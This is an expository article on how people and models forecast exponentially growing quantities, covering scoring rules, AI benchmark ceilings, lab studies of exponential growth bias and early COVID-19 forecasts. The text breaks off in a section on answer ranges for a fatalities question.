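# How well forecasters predict accelerating quantities: epidemics, AI benchmarks and computing power

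## Compounding growth and how forecasts of it are made and scored

Some quantities grow by a multiple in each period instead of by a fixed amount. The number of infected people grows this way early in an epidemic, and the computing power that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems has also grown this way. Health agencies, research institutes and online platforms ask people to forecast such quantities and later compare the forecasts with what happened. How good the forecasts look depends partly on the forecasters and partly on how the organisers ask the question and which scoring rule they use.

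Exponential growth is growth by a constant multiple per unit of time:

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here x₀ is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. Suppose a city has 1,000 cases of a disease and the number doubles every 3 days. After 15 days it has doubled five times, to 32,000. A forecaster who believes the doubling time is 4 days expects 3.75 doublings and about 13,500 cases, less than half the true number. After 30 days the city has about 1,024,000 cases and the forecaster expects about 181,000, less than a fifth. The shortfall in doublings grows steadily, from 1.25 after 15 days to 2.5 after 30, so the ratio of actual to forecast cases grows exponentially.

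This forecaster has the right kind of curve but a slightly wrong rate. People also project compounding growth as if it were closer to a straight line (exponential growth bias), or expect less continued change than the past trend implies (trend damping). Exponential growth is a straight line on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Trend extrapolation, the usual baseline for human forecasts, continues that line at its past slope.

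### Ceilings

No quantity doubles for ever. The simplest description of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped path:

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the time at which the quantity reaches half of it, and k sets the steepness. The growth rate is k(1 − x/L). A quantity at 1% of its ceiling therefore still grows at 99% of its original rate, and one at 10% of its ceiling at 90%, so early data contain almost no information about L. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, fitted a plain exponential partly because, with no sign of levelling off in the data, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

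Epidemics slow down because the disease runs out of people to infect or because people take countermeasures. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied how early forecasters could predict the slowdown. They took a standard epidemic model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and added a group in confinement. In this model, infections fall only if confinement is strict enough for each case to infect fewer than one other person on average. Under weaker confinement, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again, at a lower rate than before. They fitted the model to Spanish cases up to 29 March 2020, and only 26% of the trajectories that matched the data reached a peak under the existing measures. Spain's active cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not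 show that 26% was a bad estimate. The same spread of possible outcomes appeared when they fitted the model to error-free simulated data, so better case reporting would not have removed it.

A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems, has a more visible limit, since no score can pass 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that scores generally follow an S-curve over time, and that the real range can be narrower than 0% to 100%. Errors in a benchmark can keep the highest possible score below 100%, and random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%.

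It is hard to estimate such a ceiling from the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves to the best score to date on several benchmarks and put the ceiling at 94% for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The S-curve fitted GPQA Diamond much better than a straight line did, but on MMLU the difference was slight. For the coding benchmark HumanEval, the best-fitting curve levelled off at 104%, an impossible score.

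Benchmarks can also stop being informative before any model scores 100%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell the models apart, given the noise in the test. They found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated.

Percentage points are a poor unit close to a ceiling, so researchers often use the log-odds scale instead. The log-odds of a score s, in percent, is ln(s/(100 − s)). A score of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0, and a score of 75% has odds of 3 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.1. A score of 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and tripling them raises it only to 96.4%. On the log-odds scale, this rise is as large as the one from 50% to 75%, because both triple the odds. A logistic curve that runs from 0% to 100% becomes a straight line on this scale, which makes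 it as simple to extrapolate as exponential growth on a log scale.

Some evidence suggests that the log-odds scale is useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, hid known scores of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks and predicted them from the remaining scores. Their log-odds method had a median error of 4.6 percentage points, among the lowest they found, though two other transformations did practically as well. The test filled gaps in a table of scores and did not forecast future ones. Progress over time may not follow a straight line even on a well-chosen scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) put four measures of AI ability on log or logistic scales and found that three had sped up, with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improving two to three times as fast as the others. A line fitted only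 to the earlier models would have underestimated the later ones.

### Who forecasts, and in what form

Superforecasters are generalists selected for their excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, where many people forecast the same questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. Domain experts work professionally on the subject of the question, such as epidemiologists for an outbreak or machine-learning researchers for a benchmark. A crowd forecast combines the answers of users on a platform such as Metaculus or Good Judgment Open, without any trading. In a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar trades at 30 cents, the price suggests a probability of about 30%. Some sources group crowd forecasts with markets. For example, ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting, classes Metaculus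 questions as "market" questions, according to Epoch AI.

Forecasters also use models. Epidemiologists simulate transmission or fit curves to case counts, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts benchmark scores by assuming that they follow an S-curve as other measures of AI capability rise. Language models can also answer forecasting questions directly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they trailed professional forecasters on Metaculus in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although the gap in one quarter could have been due to chance.

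Every question needs a resolution, a way of settling it by the outcome under rules that the organisers fix in advance. The simplest kind asks for the probability of an event, for example that a city will have more than 20,000 cases on a given day. Other questions ask for a quantity, and organisers collect the answers in several ways:

- Answer ranges. The forecaster divides 100% among ranges such as "under 10,000", "10,000 to 30,000" and "over 30,000". Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that sensible ranges are hard to choose in a new outbreak, when counts vary widely between places and over time. If the outcome lands far inside an open-ended top range, the answers also do not show how far off people were.
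- Intervals. The forecaster gives a median and one or more intervals, each with a stated chance of containing the outcome. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected model forecasts for the United States, asked each team for a median and eleven intervals.
- Full distributions. The forecaster draws a probability curve over all possible values. *AI forecasting two years in* describes forecasts of this kind for the best scores on MMLU and on the mathematics benchmark MATH.

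Organisers can also ask for the date on which a quantity will reach some level, which changes how large an error looks. In the city above, cases reach 32,000 on day 15, but the forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 4 days names day 20, which is five days late. The same mistaken assumption gives a forecast of cases on day 15 that is 58% too low.

### Scoring

The crudest check is the direction of the error, and a median forecast below the outcome counts as an underestimate. Outcomes should fall above and below a good median about equally often, so a group underestimates systematically only if outcomes exceed its median on clearly more than half of its questions.

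The most common measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper score, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 30%, and 0.22 by forecasting 20% or 40%.

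The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to quantities. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of x or less, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1(x ≥ y))² dx

where 1(x ≥ y) equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "will the outcome be x or less?", added up over every possible x. For a forecast that consists of a single number, the CRPS is just the absolute error.

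When forecasters give only intervals, evaluators use the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. Each interval's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the interval missed. An 80% interval from 10,000 to 30,000 with an outcome of 32,000 scores 20,000 + 10 × 2,000 = 40,000. A wider one, from 8,000 to 40,000, gets a better score of 32,000. The weighted interval score averages such scores over several intervals and the median. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* explains how evaluators can also split it into parts for width, overprediction and underprediction, to see how much of a poor score comes from forecasts that were too low.

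An older alternative, the logarithmic score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It ignores how far the forecast was from the outcome, and the choice of score matters most when every forecast was badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues compared a vague forecast centred on 60 cases with a sharper one centred on 80, when the outcome was 190. The vague forecast did slightly better on the logarithmic score because it gave a little more probability to extreme values. The sharper forecast, which was closer, did better on the weighted interval score, with 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better) in the amended figures of Bracher, Ray and colleagues' *Correction* (2022). The closer forecast would have been more useful to a hospital planning beds, although both fell far short.

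Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecasters' stated intervals. Well-calibrated 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. In an American influenza forecasting challenge, Bracher and colleagues found that the 80% intervals of two models contained 88% and 100% of outcomes, so both models' intervals were wider than they needed to be. Coverage doesn't account for the width of the intervals and is not very informative when there are few questions. Ten questions about the same epidemic are also not independent tests, because if the disease spreads faster than expected, most of the outcomes will be higher than forecast.

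### Natural scale or log scale

Suppose the true number is 20,000, and one forecaster predicted 10,000 and another 40,000. Their errors are 10,000 and 20,000 on the natural scale but equal on a log scale, because each forecast is off by a factor of two. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue that evaluators should score epidemic forecasts on the log scale as well as the natural one. They propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome, then applying the CRPS or the weighted interval score as usual.

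Their main reason is that the log-scale error of a single-number forecast equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. Cases in the city grow by 1/3 of a doubling a day, so the forecaster who assumes 1/4 is too low by 1/12. A forecaster who is too high by 1/12 assumes a doubling time of 2.4 days and expects about 76,100 cases after 15 days. Both misjudge the growth rate by the same amount, but the low forecast misses the true 32,000 by about 18,500 and the high one by about 44,100. On the natural scale the low forecaster therefore looks more than twice as good, and the advantage grows with the length of the forecast. This affects any comparison of people who err low with people who err high.

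A second reason is that natural-scale scores give some questions far more weight than others. Bosse and colleagues estimated a relationship from European COVID-19 Forecast Hub data that implies a two-week forecast of 100,000 cases typically has a natural-scale error score about 3,000 times that of a forecast of 10 cases, so large countries and epidemic peaks dominate any average. On the log scale, the scores differed by a factor of about two.

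The CRPS and the weighted interval score are proper on both the natural and the log scale, so forecasters still cannot expect to gain under them by shading their answers downwards. The same holds for absolute error. If someone thinks that 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 cases are equally likely and has to name one number, the average absolute error is smallest on both scales for 20,000, the median. Absolute percentage error, which *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) describes as common in influenza forecasting, does reward low forecasts. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) explains that it is smallest on average for a median that gives extra weight to small values, which in this example is 10,000. Evaluators must also take logarithms before they score, because Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of a finished CRPS favours overconfident forecasts.

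The choice of scale can change how models rank. Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022. The order of the models on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their average scores shifted noticeably. On the natural scale, predicting further growth after a wave had peaked hurt scores most. On the log scale, missing the start of a new wave while numbers were still low hurt scores more. One model that tended to overshoot ranked higher for cases on the log scale. The Hub's ensemble, which combines the individual models, came first on both scales.

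The logarithm of zero is undefined, so evaluators who use the log scale add a small number to every count, and the choice of that number affects how much small places weigh. Bracher and colleagues had defended the natural scale, arguing that large outbreaks deserve the most attention. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) raises the more basic objection that a score is a questionable guide for decisions if expressing the same forecasts in different units can reverse the ranking of two forecasting systems. The logarithmic score does not have this problem, but it requires a full probability distribution, and a single outcome to which the forecaster gave zero probability makes it infinitely bad. Some evaluators compute scores on both the natural and log scales, as *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* does for COVID-19 projections in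 England.

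## Laboratory experiments on extrapolating growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people continue a growing series. In the first published experiment, *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five successive values of an index, such as one for pollution, and asked them to predict a later value. A typical series in such experiments was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Apart from rounding, each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the value five steps later is 22,026.

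People's answers fell far short of such numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the shortfall with a simple formula. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by

α · e^(βb)

A perfect forecaster has α = 1 and β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. α varied considerably between people but was typically 1 or slightly more. With α = 1 and β = 0.20, a person treats the series above as growing by a factor of 1.2 per step instead of 2.7, and expects 403 after five steps, less than 2% of the correct answer. Someone who added the last increase, 93, at every step would do better and reach 613.

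*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) splits the task into two stages, reading the growth rate from the data and applying it to later periods. Wagenaar and Timmers thought most of the error arose in the first stage. In the 1975 study, β was the same for people who extrapolated year by year and people who extrapolated in one jump. The year-by-year group used the same multiplier, which was too small, at every step.

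They then tested whether more data would help people judge the growth rate. They showed 128 psychology students at Leiden the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers, with 20 seconds per problem, and asked what value the process would reach if nothing slowed it. More data made the answers worse. For a series that should have reached about 8,100, their fitted equations imply a typical answer of about 780 from three numbers and 320 from seven. They explain this by proposing that people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is split into more numbers. β stayed close to zero, so seeing only three numbers didn't make the students more sensitive to growth, only more willing to name a large number.

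Decreasing series were much easier to extrapolate. A rising price level, for example, can also be shown as a fall in the amount of petrol that a dollar buys. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht 21 decreasing series, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of the students were about right. One group estimated when each series would reach a given level, instead of its value in 1980. The correct year was always 1980, and even the weaker students in this group answered 1980 or 1982. A decreasing series covers most of its distance in the part that people see and cannot go below zero, which leaves less room for error.

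Mathematical training gave little protection against the bias. In the 1975 study, neither mathematical sophistication nor experience with growth processes affected it, according to *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023). Timmers and Wagenaar reported that experience led people to give larger numbers, but mainly by raising α. Later, *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) found that, among 521 people, those with more mathematical knowledge underestimated growth less. But *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), the protocol for a systematic review, cites studies in which people with advanced mathematical education also showed the bias.

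### Experiments during COVID-19

In March 2020 researchers could repeat such experiments with a growing quantity that participants knew from the news. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, for the total number of US cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Because the question was about the recent past, it measured what people had learned from the news more than their ability to forecast. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, did similar work with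 German students in November 2020 and found a similarly strong bias, even after eight more months of pandemic news.

In *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022), participants from Mechanical Turk saw five weekly totals of US cases and forecast the total 3, 6 and 9 days ahead. In the first study, the last total they saw was 96,968, for 27 March 2020. Their average forecast for 30 March was 141,000, and the actual total was 166,000. Their average forecast for 5 April was 270,000, and the actual total was 341,000. Between 77% and 83% of participants' forecasts were too low at each date.

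Fansher and colleagues repeated the study with data up to 7 April, when growth had slowed. The average forecast for 10 April was still too low, at 476,000 against an actual 506,000, but the one for 16 April was too high, at 752,000 against 678,000. For 16 April, 51% of participants were too low, so the median was about right, and a minority of very high answers pulled the average up. In a third study, they presented both sets of data as coming from a hypothetical country. People again underestimated the steeper series and, for the latest date, overestimated the flatter one on average. The researchers concluded that the shape of the data had caused the difference, rather than the public's growing familiarity with the epidemic.

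These figures depend on which answers the researchers kept. In the first study, Fansher and colleagues excluded 400 of the 1,198 recruits because they forecast a running total lower than the one already reached, which is impossible. The researchers also dropped forecasts of more than ten times the last total. Without the first rule, the forecasts would have been much lower overall.

### Doubling times and dates

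The largest improvements came from changing the question. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, surveyed 459 students at Swiss universities, none studying science or engineering, on 25 and 26 March 2020. The students read about a country with 974 cases and no countermeasures. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every 3 days, which is the same rate. Some estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. Ten doublings in 30 days take 974 cases to about a million, so the two questions describe the same growth.

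| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day, without compounding, gives about 8,600, so the median of 15,000 is not far above linear growth. The median of 256,000 corresponds to eight doublings instead of ten, which is a much smaller error in the growth rate, though it is still three quarters below the correct number of cases.

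A month is a natural guess for a date question, so the answers in the last two rows may look more accurate than they should. Schonger and Sele also tested a slower scenario, in which cases grew by 9% a day, doubling every 8 days. The correct answer to the date question was then 80 days, and the median answer was 90 days for students who saw the growth rate and 80 for those who saw the doubling time. When asked for the number of cases after 30 days, the two groups gave medians of 5,000 and 15,000, and the correct answer was about 13,000. Both changes therefore helped at both speeds of growth, although asking for a date helped less at the slower speed.

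These results also qualify Wagenaar and Timmers' view that people mainly misread the growth rate. The Swiss students were given the rate, but 90% of those who saw the fast one and had to name a number of cases answered too low. Compounding 26% thirty times in one's head is hard, but doubling ten times is manageable.

Students did even worse when they had to judge the effect of measures that slowed the epidemic from the fast scenario to the slow one. The measures would have prevented about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median answer was 8,600 with growth rates and 82,000 with doubling times. The shares of students who answered too low were 94% and 87%, a difference that may be due to chance. The median estimate of how many days the country would gain was 60 with growth rates and 50 with doubling times, and the correct answer was 50.

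### Intermediate steps and warnings

Lammers and colleagues tried breaking the forecast into steps. They told all participants the current number of US cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked them to estimate the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number at four intermediate dates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of participants who estimated only the final number.

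A difference between the tasks may explain why working in steps helped here, while year-by-year forecasting made no difference in the 1975 study. The participants in 1975 had to work out the growth rate from the numbers, and a person who gets the rate wrong repeats the mistake at every step. Lammers and colleagues supplied the rate and made each step one doubling time long, so participants only had to double once per step. Working in steps seems to help people apply a rate they already know.

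Evidence on warnings is more mixed. In another study, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people wrongly think cases rise at a steady pace, and that the number was in fact doubling every three days. These participants' estimates of cases from 17 to 23 March curved upwards more than those of a control group, but the text removed only part of the bias. Because the text included both the warning and the doubling time, the experiment does not separate their effects. Jäckle and Ettensperger also reduced the bias among German students with one simple educational aid.

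Schonger and Sele measured students' awareness of the bias toward underestimating exponential growth without warning them about it. They showed the students the fast-growth question again and asked whether most other people's answers would be too low, about right or too high. Students who knew of the bias still underestimated growth drastically. People can know that their answer is probably too low without knowing how much to raise it.

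### Tables, graphs and log scales

Fansher and colleagues compared forecasts from people who saw the same five totals in a line graph, a table or a sentence in a news article. People who saw the table were the most accurate overall, but the gain was modest. For 5 April 2020, the average forecast was 281,000 from the table, 278,000 from the text and 263,000 from the graph, against an actual total of 341,000. For 16 April, when forecasts were too high, the averages were 718,000 from the table, 796,000 from the text and 807,000 from the graph, against 678,000. People who saw graphs were also 2.5 to 3.6 points more confident on a 100-point scale. This difference reversed for the steeper series in the third study, so it is less certain than the difference in accuracy.

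Graphs with a log scale might help because people extrapolate straight lines well. In Ciccione and colleagues' experiment, forecasts of straight-line trends were precise and almost unbiased, and a log scale reduced the underestimation of exponential trends. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The average growth rates ranged from 31% to 38% a day. With a log scale, estimates were near the correct number for the 31% outbreak and better than those from a linear scale for the 34% one. At higher rates, the log scale clearly helped only when the linear graph's axis ran to 10,000 cases, far above the data, making the early growth look flat.

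This result is less general than it seems, for two reasons. Hutzler and colleagues explained log scales to the volunteers beforehand. They also made growth slow down a little every day, as it had in the real epidemic, so a perfectly straight line on the log graph would have ended too high. Some of the accuracy at 31% may therefore come from volunteers estimating cautiously, which would have offset the slowdown.

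Readers who get no explanation often misread log graphs. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed 95 students in Vilnius graphs of fictional case counts for three countries, on either an ordinary or a log scale. One question asked for the number of cases at a point halfway between the lines for 100 and 1,000. On a log scale this is about 300, but many students answered 500. 42% of the students with the log graph were right, compared with 86% of those with the ordinary one. Another question asked in which of two periods cases had risen more, and 42% of the log group and 95% of the ordinary group were right.

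The same students predicted the course of an outbreak better from the log graph, but it did not make their numerical estimates reliable. They were asked whether cases in the Czech Republic would develop like those in Spain, where a large outbreak had started earlier, or like those in Finland, where the outbreak was small. Of the students with the log graph, 96% correctly chose Spain, compared with 60% of those with the ordinary graph. Asked to estimate the number of Czech cases on day 10, however, students with the ordinary graph answered too low and students with the log graph too high. The log graph helped computer science students no more than language students.

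Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then gave the students a short lesson explaining both scales. The lesson reduced errors on each scale and helped the computer science students more than the others. Practice without teaching had a weaker effect. About half of the people in Fansher and colleagues' second study had also taken part in the first. Their error fell slightly more than that of newcomers, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The benefit was mainly among people who had worked with graphs.

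### Trend damping

People may forecast growth too low because of exponential growth bias, a mistake in arithmetic or perception. A rival explanation is that they expect growth to slow down, and are often right. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) examines why people flatten trends of many kinds, forecasting too low when a series is rising and too high when it is falling. The usual explanation was that people start from the last data point and do not move far enough from it. The paper argues that people instead combine the trend they see with their experience of how fast things normally grow.

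Harvey and Reimers showed people series of 50 points on a screen and asked them to forecast the next eight. The series were power curves or straight lines with random noise, not exponentials. In the first experiment, with 662 people in the analysis, forecasts for steep, accelerating curves were too low, as expected. Forecasts for curves that were already levelling off were too high. Harvey and Reimers call this second error anti-damping, and it cannot come from moving too little from the last point. The second experiment used straight lines and found the same pattern, with forecasts too low for steep lines and too high for shallow ones. More noise made both errors larger.

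People who had seen mostly steep curves in the session also forecast higher values for the same curve than people who had seen mostly shallow ones. To test whether the whole effect came from people drifting towards the session's average, a third experiment showed each person only one series. Damping still appeared, along with weaker anti-damping. This is the main evidence that people bring an expectation about growth from outside the laboratory.

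The expectation that trends will flatten has some basis in fact. Animal populations, tumours, energy consumption and the spread of technologies tend to follow S-shaped curves, and Harvey and Reimers cite studies of each. In a comparison on 1,001 real series, a forecasting method that gradually flattened, or damped, the trend was more accurate at longer horizons than the same method with a straight trend, and a later test on 3,003 series confirmed this. Damping also helped more when the data were noisy, and people damp more under the same conditions.

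In the city with 1,000 cases that have been doubling every 3 days, extrapolation gives 32,000 cases after 15 days. A forecaster who expects some slowing, and assumes an average doubling time of 5 days, predicts 8,000. If growth stays exponential, the forecast of 8,000 is a quarter of the true number. If growth instead follows a logistic curve with the same initial rate and a ceiling of 10,000, the city will have about 7,800 cases. The forecast of 8,000 is then 2.5% too high, and the extrapolation is about four times the true number.

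If one case in ten needs a hospital bed, a hospital that relies on the damped forecast prepares 800 beds. It is 2,400 beds short if growth is exponential and has about 20 spare if growth is logistic. The early data are of little use for choosing between the two forecasts.

The American counts in Fansher and colleagues' first study resemble the logistic case. During the last week that participants saw, cases rose from 19,367 to 96,968, doubling about every 3 days. At that rate, cases would have reached about 770,000 nine days later, on 5 April. The participants' average of 270,000 was too low, but it was much closer to the actual 341,000 on both linear and log scales. In the April data, too, continuing the latest growth rate would have overshot by more than the participants did. This does not show that they foresaw the effect of lockdowns, since people underestimated the same steep series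 when it was presented as a hypothetical country's.

Harvey and Reimers' explanation does not account for every result. Schonger and Sele told participants that cases would keep growing by 26% a day, and Wagenaar and Timmers told students to assume that nothing would slow the process. Neither group had good reason to expect a slowdown, so a large part of their errors must come from difficulty with compounding. But a tendency to straighten exponential curves does not explain why people forecast too high for a shallow straight line. Both mechanisms probably operate. Both would also make people underestimate by more when growth is faster, as Schonger and Sele, Fansher and colleagues and the 1975 study found, so this finding does not distinguish between them.

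Helping people to compound correctly improves a forecast only if the growth rate lasts. Lammers and colleagues raised people's estimates by having them work through repeated doublings every three days. At that rate, US cases would have risen 25-fold in the two weeks after 27 March 2020, but they rose only about fivefold. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that logistic models may be more appropriate for long-run questions.

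### How the experiments differ from real forecasting

Most participants were students or online workers who answered quickly and without tools. Timmers and Wagenaar allowed 30 seconds per problem and told students not to use formal mathematics. Schonger and Sele asked participants not to use calculators and paid everyone 10 Swiss francs regardless of their answers, so nobody had a reason to cheat. These are good conditions for measuring intuition, but a professional forecaster can compound any growth rate in a spreadsheet. The forecaster has to judge which rate to use and how long it will last, and experiments that state the rate in the question don't test that judgment. Experiments that show real data, such as Fansher and colleagues', come closer to testing it, but their participants had only five numbers and a short article to work with, and no time to look into testing, lockdowns or the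 experience of other countries.

The lack of rewards for accuracy is probably a smaller problem. In their second experiment, Harvey and Reimers paid bonuses to the most accurate tenth of participants, and damping was about as strong as in the unpaid first experiment. Lammers and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people still underestimated exponential growth when paid for correct answers.

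In Harvey and Reimers' first two experiments, people saw the true continuation and a score after each of 20 series, but their forecasts still showed damping and anti-damping on average. The researchers had no comparison group without feedback, so they could not tell whether feedback had reduced the error. Participants also got feedback within seconds, whereas someone forecasting an epidemic may wait weeks for the outcome and then face a different disease.

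The experiments also did not let people exchange arguments or revise their answers, as forecasting tournaments often do. Just combining the answers would not have helped much in the hardest version of Schonger and Sele's task, because nine in ten students erred in the same direction, and a median cancels errors only when they fall on both sides of the truth.

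## Forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in early 2020

Many people who forecast the COVID-19 epidemic in early 2020 expected far too few cases, even though they had the spreadsheets, time and colleagues that laboratory participants lacked. The best-known example comes from Good Judgment, a forecasting company that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. Its superforecasters came from the most accurate 1–2% of entrants in government-funded tournaments between 2011 and 2015, or later from the top few users of its public platform, Good Judgment Open, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

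### The 200,000-case question

By 27 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) had reported 2,798 cases of the new disease. The next day Good Judgment Open posted *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), a question about WHO's count on 20 March. Forecasters divided 100% probability among five ranges, the highest of which was "more than 200,000".

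On 20 February the superforecasters gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases. They saw no reason to change this forecast over the next two weeks, according to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reported on 13 March that they had raised it to 13%, with 86% still on "100,000 to 200,000". WHO announced 209,839 cases on 19 March, and the question closed a day early in the top range. Scored as answers to a yes-or-no question about exceeding 200,000 cases, the 3% and 13% forecasts have Brier scores of 0.94 and 0.76, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

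In February, some evidence supported a low probability of a large rise in cases. WHO's *Disease outbreak updates* (2020) reported a total of 75,724 cases on 20 February. China had 399 new cases that day and other places had 131, including 79 on the cruise ship Diamond Princess. At that pace, the world would have had about 91,000 cases by 20 March. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, an essay from April 2020, argues that the scale of the pandemic was very hard to foresee in mid-February. It cites the US stock market's record high on 12 February and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when a US government projection allowed for a million cases but about 30,000 occurred.

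This defence doesn't cover the forecast of 13 March. The world total then stood at 125,288 cases, which WHO later corrected to 125,260. To exceed 200,000 eight days later, it had to grow by 60%, which meant doubling in about 12 days or less. In the previous week it had grown by only 31%, a doubling time of about 18 days. At that rate there would be about 171,000 cases on 20 March, so even a forecaster with no exponential growth bias could have extrapolated from recent growth and chosen the wrong range.

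Treating the total as one growing quantity was a mistake because China's count had almost stopped rising, while the count in the rest of the world was tripling every week. The figures come from the 5, 12 and 19 March 2020 issues of WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report*.

| Date | China | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 80,565 | 14,768 | 95,333 |
| 12 March | 80,981 | 44,279 | 125,260 |
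| 19 March | 81,174 | 128,665 | 209,839 |

With China's count flat, the world total would reach 200,000 by 20 March only if the rest of the world had about 119,000 cases by then, which meant cases there had to double at least every 5.6 days. In the week to 12 March they doubled every 4.4 days. Another week at that rate would have brought the world total to about 214,000 on 19 March, 2% above the actual count. Growth outside China could have slowed by a fifth and the total would still have reached 200,000 by 20 March.

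The same calculation was possible on 5 March, two weeks after the 3% forecast. Cases outside China had risen by 17% in a day, a rate at which they would double about every 4.5 days. Reaching 200,000 by 20 March required doubling about every 5 days. One day's growth is a noisy measure of the trend, and a forecaster had good reason to doubt that it would last for 15 days, but a probability of 3% gave very little weight to the possibility that it would.

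In its published reasoning, Eurasia Group projected nearly linear growth. It noted that the total had risen by about 5,000 on one day and 7,000 on the next, and projected about 190,000 cases by 20 March "at this rate", or roughly 8,000 a day. This projection was not far off. Its 13% probability of more than 200,000 cases was much worse, because combined with an expected total of 190,000 it implied that Eurasia Group knew the total to within a few percent. Eurasia Group itself warned that wider spread and more testing could easily push the count past 200,000.

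Some countries had already slowed their epidemics. South Korea reported 114 new cases on 12 March, on top of about 7,750 earlier cases, while Italy reported 2,313 on top of about 10,150. A forecaster could reasonably expect Italy to follow South Korea eventually, but this would make little difference to a one-week forecast. A commenter on the forum post *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts* points out that new measures barely affect the case count within seven days, because newly infected people take several days to develop symptoms, a few more to get a test and longer still to get the result.

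### Answer ranges that were too low

Whoever set the answer ranges also expected a small epidemic. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) opened on 21 February and covered deaths up to 1 June. WHO had counted 2,009 deaths by 19 February. The answer ranges ran from "less than 2,500" to "more than 5,500".

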